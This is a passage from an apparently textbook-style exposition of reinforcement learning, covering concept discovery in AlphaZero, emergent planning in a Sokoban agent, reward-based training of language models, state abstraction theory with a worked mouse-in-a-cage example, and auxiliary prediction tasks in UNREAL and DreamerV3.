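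A probe shows that a simple formula can extract information about a concept from a layer's activations. But the network may not use that information, or the layer may instead encode something that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether behavior changes as expected. However, this may create an unnatural pattern of activations that simply disrupts the network.

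### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to test for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without naming them beforehand. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations, involving as few activations as possible, along which the higher-rated line scored higher at each step. This direction might represent whatever the higher-rated plan was meant to increase, such as piece activity.

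They then discarded most candidates, keeping only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed example positions to another AI agent and measured whether it improved faster on positions of the same kind. A concept counted as new if directions from human games could not easily reproduce it. AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions than grandmasters' games in the last layers, but fewer on the raw board.

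In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve chess positions built around concepts drawn from AlphaZero. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried again, and their choices agreed with AlphaZero's more often than before. With only four players and a before-and-after comparison, it is hard to rule out that they simply got used to the type of puzzle. Still, the result is some evidence that reward and search can lead to ideas that human players had missed over centuries, and that these ideas are general enough for people to apply to new positions.

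### Planning in an agent with no built-in planner

AlphaZero's designers gave it a search procedure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent can learn to plan without being given one. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The character can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner may prevent it from finishing the level many moves later.

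The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate world model. Its recurrent network keeps a memory from step to step and runs three rounds of computation before each move. The memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, with 32 activations per square in each of three layers. The agent trained on 250 million steps of play.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. For both, the answer can also be "never". These facts describe the agent's future behavior, so the researchers had to let it finish a level before labeling the squares. A probe that read only the 32 activations for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe that read the board. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions typically formed connected routes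 from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later behavior better with each extra round of computation.

This did not show whether the agent uses the routes. To test that, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

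| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe pattern | Agent's own route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random patterns on the agent's own route varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so almost any disturbance can sometimes divert it. The box's route in layer 3 is the most convincing case, because random patterns hardly ever worked there. That difference is hard to explain unless the agent uses these representations to decide where to push.

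The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time to think. The agent was not rewarded for planning itself, but predicting where the boxes would go helped it choose its next push, so the errors could train it to make those predictions. The network's grid-shaped memory probably helped too. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

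### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities that researchers usually study separately, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalization. This claim about what an agent will learn while pursuing a goal is much broader than the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals that a reward can express.

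Researchers often give each ability its own objective, such as recognizing objects for perception or predicting the next word for language, and then have trouble combining the abilities. Silver and colleagues instead start from a single goal in a rich environment. A robot that earns reward for a clean kitchen would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where they go, and understand when someone says that guests are coming. Each ability would increase its reward, and they would fit together because they serve the same goal. Silver and colleagues conclude that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a route to artificial general intelligence.

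In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless. He argued that the paper repeatedly asserts that known abilities are consistent with reward maximization but gives no specific evidence. Consistency is weak support because, for any behavior, someone could invent a reward that it maximizes. A possible reply is that the paper proposes a research program and does not claim to prove it. Course slides from McGill University describe it as a thought experiment about whether one problem could cover all of these abilities. AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent provide specific evidence of the kind Roitblat wanted, but only in small worlds with exact rules, where neither needed language or social intelligence.

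Vamplew and colleagues doubted that a single number can represent conflicting objectives. Even if it can, an ability may be useful for getting reward without being learnable from it. A robot that starts with random movements may never clean a plate, in which case it learns nothing from the reward for clean plates. Silver and colleagues do not promise that an agent would learn within any particular amount of experience.

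Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, restated the idea after language models had shown how much a system can learn from human text. They predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman by learning "predominantly" from experience, with rewards from measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results. This version is easier to defend because "predominantly" allows agents to begin with human data, but that also makes it a weaker claim about reward alone.

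### Twenty choices and one reward

How much experience is too much depends on how often the agent gets a reward by chance. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices with two options each. Only one sequence is correct, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it gets all of them right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

At one attempt per minute, the first success takes two years on average, and the chance of still having no success after 1,048,576 attempts is about 37%. Before its first success, the agent predicts 0 and receives 0, so every error is zero and no weight changes.

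The agent still has more to learn after its first success. With one-step Q-learning and a table entry for each sequence of choices so far, value spreads back one choice at a time, as in the 100-step corridor. The agent then has to get the first 19 choices right by chance before it can learn the 19th, which takes another 524,288 attempts on average. Each later stage takes half as long as the one before, so the total is about 2.1 million attempts, even if the agent always repeats the choices it has learned. Methods that update the whole sequence at once shorten the learning after the first reward but not the wait for that reward.

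A reward after each correct choice would remove the problem, because the agent would need only about two tries per choice, or 40 in all. AlphaZero avoids the problem by playing against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Some games end in checkmate even when both sides move at random, and wins never become too rare to learn from as the program improves.

An agent can also begin with better guesses, much as language models do. If it has a 90% chance of making each choice correctly, it completes the whole sequence with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and gets its first reward after about eight attempts on average.

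### Language models get their concepts before their reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of human text. This stage, called pretraining, produces the base model and gives it most of its concepts, including those it uses in mathematics. The model may later be trained with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces these steps to earlier methods that sampled many solutions, scored them and trained on the good ones.

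The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has no value function. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an *A* of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, just as in the 20-choice task. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the shortage of reward as especially severe when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

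*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this type, carried out at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without an intermediate stage of training on worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition, the model's average accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

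Its responses also grew much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which a reward for correct answers does nothing to prevent. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a later model that also trained on example solutions, so it is a less pure test of reward.)

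The 15.6% matters as much as the 77.9% because the base model could already solve some of these problems, so it received rewards from the beginning. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it.

### Does reward create abilities or select them?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute by claiming that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the model trained with reward. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with reward did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up when *k* was large.

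Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, A and B, on any attempt. Suppose also that after training, it always solves A and never solves B.

| Model | Problems solved with 1 attempt | Problems solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training with reward | 50% | 50% |

Training made the model five times as accurate on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it can solve at all. The 2025 study reports cases like problem B, where the base model finds a correct solution but the trained model no longer does.

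When *k* is large, a correct answer on the test does not prove that the base model reached it by correct reasoning. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time.

The idea that a solution is "already present" is also too loose, because a model that gives every word some small probability contains every possible proof in this sense. AlphaZero's untrained network played chess badly, but it gave all legal moves roughly equal probability, so it could in principle have played any of its later games. With 30 legal moves per turn, the probability of a particular sequence of 40 moves is about 1 in 10⁵⁹. It is more useful to ask how unlikely a solution was before training, and for many of the problems in this dispute, a few hundred attempts were enough to find one. On that evidence, reward did much less for these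 language models than for AlphaZero, which also had to learn the concepts.

Reward may take a language model further if something else first helps it succeed on problems it can't reliably solve by itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find problems at or beyond a base model's limit, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then trained it with reward. Performance improved with both one attempt and 256 attempts across three model families. Because the teacher introduced the new reasoning patterns, the result does not show that training with reward alone could have produced them.

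The reward may not even shape the written reasoning much. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning and whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. This fits the mechanism in the robot's network. A reward for the final answer trains the earlier steps only to the extent that the answer depends on them.

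The newest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), uses interventions instead of comparing scores. It changes how a base model behaves on hard competition problems to find which changes reproduce the gains of the reward-trained version, and it separates the opening words of a solution from the later ones. Its title attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If so, training with reward would do more than make existing solutions more frequent, but much less than teach the model mathematics. The study examines only one trained model, so other models may have gained something different.

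## Which differences between states an agent can ignore

The cleaning robot's network learned to use the charger's light and ignore the window blind, because only the light helped it predict reward. The theory of state abstraction works out more generally which differences an agent can ignore without losing reward. If a state abstraction φ puts the state *s* in the category φ(s), the agent learns values for categories instead of states, and the Q-learning update becomes

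Q(φ(s), a) ← Q(φ(s), a) + α [ r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′) − Q(φ(s), a) ]

### Merging four states into two

A simulated mouse lives in a cage with two positions, one with food and one empty. A light is on or off at random when each episode starts, which makes four states. The mouse can eat, move to the other position, or press a button that turns the light on if it is off. Eating the food brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Everything else brings 0, and γ = 0.9.

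When the mouse is at the food, eating returns 1. Pressing the button first delays the meal by a step and returns 0.9, and walking away and back returns 0.81. When the mouse is at the empty position, moving returns 0.9, while trying to eat or pressing the button wastes a step and returns 0.81. None of these returns depends on the light, so the mouse can treat the four states as two categories, "food" and "empty", without losing any reward.

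The two categories form a smaller Markov decision process. Its reward for an action in category *x* is a weighted average over the states in that category:

R(x, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a)

The weights ω(s) add up to 1 within each category, and in practice they reflect how often the agent visits each state. The same weights give the probabilities of moving between categories. In this cage the weights make no difference, because merged states bring the same rewards and lead to the same categories.

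### The ladder of state abstractions

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of grouping. Each allows every merger the previous one allows, and usually more. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes the guarantees. In the table, "planning" means computing the best policy for the smaller process when its rewards and probabilities are known.

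| What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model: the reward for each action and the chance of reaching each category | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under the optimal policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the highest-valued actions are still optimal |
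| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

The mouse's two categories meet the strictest condition, since merged states share the whole model. Grouping states by optimal action values lets more of them merge. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now is worth the same as a reward of 1 one step later, so two states that offer these rewards can share a category if the values of their other actions also match. The merged process may not be Markov, because the agent's history could help predict when the reward will come. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that near-optimal behavior is still guaranteed in some cases, and that dropping the Markov requirement allows much larger categories.

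The third and fourth rows give different groupings if the cage is changed slightly so that turning on the light brings a reward of 0.05. Pressing the button at the food and then eating now returns 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 if the light was off and 0.9 if it was already on. A grouping that preserves all optimal action values must therefore separate these two states, even though the mouse should ignore the button and eat in both. The mouse can keep its two categories if the grouping only has to preserve the best action and its value.

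Walsh and colleagues use a grid world to show how much this can save. Each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a color and a counter. Changing the counter always wastes 1 unit of reward, while the amount wasted by changing the color depends on the current color. A grouping by optimal action values can therefore drop the counter but must keep the color, while a grouping by best action and value can drop both. If the color and the counter have 100 possible values each, every position on the grid needs 10,000 table entries per action without abstraction, 100 with the first grouping and one with the second. Grouping by best action alone also drops the vertical position, and planning then produces a worse policy.

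### When knowing the best action is not enough

An agent that ignores too many differences between states can make a mistake even in a state it hasn't merged with another. Suppose the light now shows how much food is in the dish, and eating there gives a reward of 1 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off. The button no longer works, a door locks behind the mouse when it reaches the food, and a crumb that gives a reward of 0.3 lies at the empty position. Eating the crumb also ends the episode.

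At the dish, the mouse should eat whether the light is on or off, so a grouping by best action merges those two states. If the mouse arrives there equally often with the light on and off, it learns a value of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for eating. From the empty position, going to the dish then seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, which is more than the 0.3 for the crumb. This is the right choice when the light is on, but when it is off, the mouse gives up the crumb for a meal worth 0.09 after discounting.

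More experience does not correct the error, because the mouse keeps going to the dish in both conditions and the average stays at 0.55. The mouse always takes the best action at the dish, but it cannot tell when the dish is worth visiting. Merging states only when they also share the value of the best action prevents this mistake.

### A reward that makes the light matter

In a variant of the original cage, turning on the light gives a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.05. The table shows the return from each action if the mouse acts optimally afterward.

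| State | Eat | Move | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, light on | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Food, light off | 1 | 0.909 | 1.1 |
| Empty, light on | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Empty, light off | 0.909 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

With the light off, the mouse should press the button and then go for the food. A mouse with only the categories "food" and "empty" cannot do this because it cannot tell whether it has already pressed the button. If it presses the button whenever the category is "food", it never eats. With one fixed action per category, it does best to ignore the button, and it loses 0.1 or 0.11 whenever an episode begins in the dark. It has little reason to suspect a problem, because pressing sometimes brings 0.2 and sometimes nothing, which looks like chance.

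Only the reward has changed, and the cage works as before. A merger that loses no reward when the bonus is 0 or 0.05 does lose reward when it is 0.2. So in a given world, the reward determines which categories are adequate, which supports the objection to Aronowitz that categories only pass on the reward's influence. But several sets of categories can be adequate for the same reward. With no bonus, a mouse that tracks all four states and one that tracks two can both reach the best policy, so the reward does not determine which categories the mouse will have.

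### Measuring how different two states are

States in realistic environments rarely match exactly, so it helps to measure how far apart they are. In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced bisimulation metrics, which compare two states by their rewards and by where they lead. A common version is

d(s, t) = max over *a* of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Although *d* appears in its own definition, a program can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge.

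When each action has only one possible next state, as in the cage, W is the distance between the two next states. Without a bonus, the distance between the two food states is 0. With a bonus of 0.2, it is 0.2, because pressing earns 0.2 in one state and nothing in the other, and both then lead to the same state.

States at distance 0 under a bisimulation metric are bisimilar. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, treats bisimulation as another name for preserving the whole model. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes the two and finds that bisimulation can allow coarser groupings of states than preserving the whole model does.

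The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, but the distance can be far larger than that difference because the metric takes the worst case over all actions. In the original cage, the food and empty positions have values of 1 and 0.9, yet their distance is 1.81. The worst case here is trying to eat, which brings a reward of 1 at the food position and 0 at the empty one. It also ends the episode only at the food position, which adds another 0.81.

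If no action ever brings any reward, every distance between states is 0 and all states merge, however different they look. An agent that has not yet found any reward is in much the same position, because its experience gives it no reward-based reason to keep two states apart.

### Models that only have to be right about value

The same idea applies to world models. An agent that plans does not need a model that predicts everything, as long as the model leads to the right values. Christopher Grimm and colleagues called this value equivalence in 2020. Roughly, a model is value equivalent to the world if

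r_model(s, a) + γ 𝔼_model[v(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ 𝔼[v(s′)]

for every value function *v* that the agent will use in planning. The full definition also specifies the policies for which this must hold. The more policies and functions it includes, the fewer models qualify, until only an accurate model is left.

A model in which the mouse's light is always off is wrong about the light half of the time, but without a bonus it still gives the right value for every action. With a bonus of 0.2, it is no longer value equivalent, because it predicts the bonus even when the light is already on. A model can also simplify random outcomes. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, a model in which the action always leads to a state worth 0.5 gives the same expected value.

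DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, is the best-known program of this type. It looks ahead with a model that it learns, whereas AlphaZero used the exact rules of chess. The model is trained to predict the reward, the value and the moves that the search will choose, but not to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and also learned to play Atari video games, which shows that a model can support strong planning without reproducing what the agent sees. MuZero is not a pure test of value equivalence, though, because it trains on the search's moves as well as on rewards and values.

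### The cost of merging states that are nearly alike

Grouping by exact values has a practical problem. An agent usually has to solve the task before it knows the optimal values, and by then it no longer needs the categories to find a solution. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, asked how much an agent loses if merged states are only approximately alike. They allowed two states to share a category if, for every action, their optimal action values differ by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in return from any starting state is then at most

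2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps, which are easy to follow with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

1. The action values in the smaller process differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1.
2. The chosen action may look up to 0.1 too good and the best action up to 0.1 too bad, so each choice can cost up to 0.2.
3. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2.

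With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so ignoring a difference of 0.01 in action values could reduce the return by as much as a fifth of that maximum. At ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 10 and guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.005, so agents that plan further ahead need much more precise categories to get any guarantee.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. With a bonus of 0.05 for the light, the action values of the mouse's merged states differ by up to 0.05. This gives a bound of 10, but the mouse loses nothing. With a bonus of 0.2, the bound is 40 and the largest loss is 0.11.

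Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman also bounded the loss from merging states with nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities. This bound grows with the number of states. With only four states and the same γ and ε, it is 74, more than seven times the largest possible return. Preserving the whole model is the safest condition when the match is exact, but small errors in the probabilities can add up over many states and steps.

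These bounds measure only the loss from ignoring differences and leave out the benefit of large categories to an agent with little experience, such as one that has played only a few games of tic-tac-toe. The best categories for such an agent may therefore be coarser than those for an experienced agent with the same reward. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) developed an algorithm that uses statistical tests to balance this loss and benefit when choosing among abstractions.

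### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) used this theory to choose an agent's human-readable concepts, which people usually select by hand. Their agents turn an image into yes-or-no answers about these concepts, such as whether the paddle is above the middle, and then choose an action from the answers alone. Two states with the same answers are in the same category.

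Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, starts from an agent that has already learned the task without concepts. It takes states from that agent's play and, for every pair, computes the largest difference in action values:

D(s, t) = max over *a* of |Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)|

It then picks a limited number of concepts so that the pairs they fail to separate have small differences. If the mouse could have only one concept, the algorithm would choose "at the food" because it would leave pairs with a difference of 0 in the original cage, while "light on" would leave pairs with a difference of 0.19.

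The researchers tested the method in five environments. It could choose a quarter of the available concepts, and the agents received correct answers to every question. Compared with the best of three simpler selection methods, it improved the score by 159% in a pole-balancing task, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, 28% in a maze with a key and a door, and 5% in the video game Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When the answers came from a trained image network that was sometimes wrong, either the method or a variant designed for such errors was best or close to best in all four environments tested.

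More training cannot make up for a missing distinction between states. In the pole-balancing task, agents with two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100, while agents with three scored 77 even though 5% of the answers were wrong.

The 2ε/(1 − γ)² bound applies to the chosen concepts, where ε is the largest difference they hide. But the proof that the algorithm minimizes ε covers a stricter version than the one tested. The experiments dropped a constraint that the researchers considered too pessimistic. The method also needs an agent that has already solved the task and a list of concepts from people or a language model. The results are good evidence that action values can identify useful categories, but they leave open how an agent could invent them.

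### Choosing an abstraction by how well it predicts value

An agent that chooses its categories while it learns faces a further difficulty, because its categories affect what it does and therefore what data it gets. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) describes a four-state world where this goes wrong. From the starting state, the agent moves at random to one of two rooms, A or B. In room A, only action *a* can lead to a rewarding state, and in room B, only action *b* can, each with a small probability. Otherwise, the agent lands in A or B at random again.

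One candidate abstraction keeps the rooms apart and another merges them. Suppose the agent prefers whichever abstraction better predicts the next of its own categories. If the rooms are merged, the agent can almost always predict correctly that it will be in a room, but if they are kept apart, it has to predict a coin toss. It therefore merges them, although the rooms require different actions. The agent cannot detect this mistake from the sequence of merged categories, and the lost reward grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Predicting reward as well does not help, because both abstractions predict it perfectly from their categories.

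Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent can avoid this trap by judging abstractions on how well they predict value. They use an existing algorithm called GOLF, which starts with every value function that at least one candidate abstraction can express. Before each episode, it discards any function that fits past rewards and next-state values clearly worse than the best available predictor of the same targets. The agent then acts on the remaining function that predicts the highest value. If that prediction was too high, the episode's results help to eliminate the function.

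The bound on total reward lost, compared with an optimal agent, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 times as much experience, it is about 10 times as large, so the bound on average loss per step falls to about a tenth. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, which is about 14 for a million candidates.

The theorem assumes that

- the correct abstraction is among the candidates, and the agent can tell from each observation which of its categories it is in;
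- rewards and transitions between categories depend only on the current category and the action;
- every episode begins in the same state.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet for an agent that must form its own categories. The agent could include every possible grouping as a candidate, but Kandemir and Çelikok also show that, in the worst case, its guarantee is then essentially no better than that of an agent that groups nothing. The candidates must therefore be restricted in advance for abstraction to help. The bound covers lost reward, not computing time, and checking every value function is impractical in large problems. The paper is a preprint, and Kandemir and Çelikok disclose that AI systems contributed at every stage, including the counterexamples, so the proofs still need independent checking.

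### Categories that fit only one reward

Categories that are perfect for one reward can be inadequate for another. Suppose the mouse has learned its two categories in the original cage, and the rule changes so that food brings a reward only when the light is on. A mouse that starts at the food should now eat if the light is on, and otherwise press the button and then eat, which earns 0.95 on average. With the old categories and one fixed action for each, it can do no better than eat at once, which earns 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.5 on average. Choosing at random between eating and pressing would raise the average to about 0.67 at most.

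The second part of the theorem on choosing abstractions by value allows the reward to change before every episode, even if an opponent picks the new reward. The agent recomputes its values from all of its past experience. But each new reward must depend only on distinctions that the correct abstraction makes, so the guarantee would not help a mouse whose candidate abstractions all ignored the light.

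One remedy is to prepare for several tasks at once. The method of Walsh and colleagues solves a sample of tasks and keeps every variable that matters in at least one of them. They warn that a small sample may miss a variable that a new task needs. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees for a distribution of tasks. Both approaches require some knowledge of which tasks the agent will face.

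Even if the reward rule stays the same, the world can change so that an agent needs a distinction it could previously ignore. If the mouse moves to a cage where the food door opens only when the light is on, it needs to track whether the light is on, even though food is still the only reward. The reward in the first cage gave it no reason to do this. To be ready for the second cage, it would have had to learn the distinction another way, for example by learning to predict more than reward.

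## Representations learned by predicting more than reward

A mouse that has to predict both its reward and what it will see next has a reason to learn about the light in its cage from the start. Researchers call it an auxiliary prediction when an agent learns to predict something other than reward to improve its representation.

The main argument for auxiliary predictions is that they give the agent far more to learn from. In the 20-choice task, the agent learned nothing before its first reward. An agent that takes an 84 × 84 color image as input receives 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers at every step and can check a prediction against each one. Its network can therefore learn to recognize walls and doors before the agent receives any reward.

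In the simplest arrangement, the agent trains one network on a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are:

L = L_reward + λL_aux

Both losses adjust the layers that the two tasks share, and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. While the reward loss is flat, only the auxiliary loss shapes the representation, so what the agent is trained to predict affects which categories it forms.

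### Extra tasks in UNREAL

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, which adds three tasks to A3C, a standard agent of the time that learns a policy and a value function.

| Task | Input | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel control | The current image and the agent's memory | How much each action will let the agent change each of 400 patches of the image | Q-learning error |
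| Reward prediction | Three recent images | Whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero | Classification error |
| Value replay | Stored recent experience | The return | Squared error |

In pixel control, each patch of the image has its own reward, equal to the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. The network learns separate action values for each patch. The agent never acts on these values, which are used only to train the shared layers. Because rewards are rare, reward prediction draws half of its training examples from moments just before a reward. This sampling would distort a value function, but the agent doesn't use the reward predictor to choose actions.

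On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game with mazes and laser tag, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, while A3C averaged 54%. UNREAL matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. The paper's claim that the final score more than doubled is true of the median (92% against 45%) but not of the average. These figures come from each agent's best three runs in a search over settings, so they show how each agent performs when well tuned.

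Jaderberg and colleagues also compared different prediction tasks on three maze levels. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than only predicting them, which worked better than reconstructing the image. An agent that reconstructed the image learned faster at first than plain A3C but finished with lower scores. The researchers hypothesize that reconstruction overemphasized irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

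Pixel control has a similar weakness. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that pixel control biases the features toward whatever changes the pixels most, and that giving it too large a weight could lead the agent to seek out randomness. The right weight also depends on the game. Jaderberg and colleagues searched weights between 0.01 and 0.1 for Labyrinth and between 0.0001 and 0.01 for Atari.

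### Reconstructing observations in DreamerV3

Reconstruction has worked much better as part of a world model. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, learns such a model and trains its policy on trajectories the model predicts.

1. It updates a memory *h* from the previous memory, representation and action.
2. It guesses the next representation *z* from *h* alone, before using the new image.
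3. Its encoder computes *z* from *h* and the new image *x*.
4. It uses *h* and *z* to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward *r* and whether the episode continues, *c*.

The loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −log p(x | h, z) − log p(r | h, z) − log p(c | h, z)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) and L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here *q* is the encoder's probability distribution over *z*, *p* is the guess from step 2, and KL measures how far apart they are. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that the algorithm treats as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the guess toward the representation, and L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, makes the representation easier to guess. Minimizing these two terms alone could produce a representation that is easy to guess because it contains no information. The maximum prevents this by switching both terms off once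 the mismatch falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

The policy and value function then learn from imagined sequences of representations, up to 16 steps long, without generating any images. Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized algorithms on most of more than 150 tasks. In each of ten training runs in the video game Minecraft, the agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of play. Getting a diamond requires finding or making a sequence of 12 items, and the agent had no human examples to learn from. The researchers made the game somewhat easier by providing ready-made crafting actions and speeding up the breaking of blocks.

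Hafner and colleagues tested which signal mattered by training two restricted versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one version, the representation could not learn from errors in predicting reward and value, and in the other it could not learn from reconstruction errors. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 therefore got most of its useful categories from learning to reproduce its inputs, though reward still determined what the policy pursued.

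Dreamer 4, which followed later in 2025, learned its world model from recorded Minecraft play and obtained diamonds without practicing in the game. It is a better demonstration of learning in imagination, but its use of recorded play makes it a weaker test of what an agent can learn from scratch.

Reconstruction can fail when an important object is small. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about 0.1% of it, so leaving out the ball barely raises a model's reconstruction loss, even if the game depends on it.

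### Predicting the agent's own next representation

An agent can avoid drawing pixels by predicting its own next representation instead. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, associates this change with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who proposed it to avoid modeling unpredictable noise. The usual loss is

L = ‖ g(f(h), a) − f̄(h′) ‖²

*h* is the agent's history so far, and *h′* is the history one step later. The encoder *f* turns a history into a representation, *g* predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, and *f̄*, a copy of the encoder, supplies the target for that prediction.

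Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, showed how self-prediction fits into the theory of state abstraction. If a representation gives the right optimal action values and also predicts its own next value, the agent can recover the expected reward from it:

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ 𝔼[max Q(z′, a′)]

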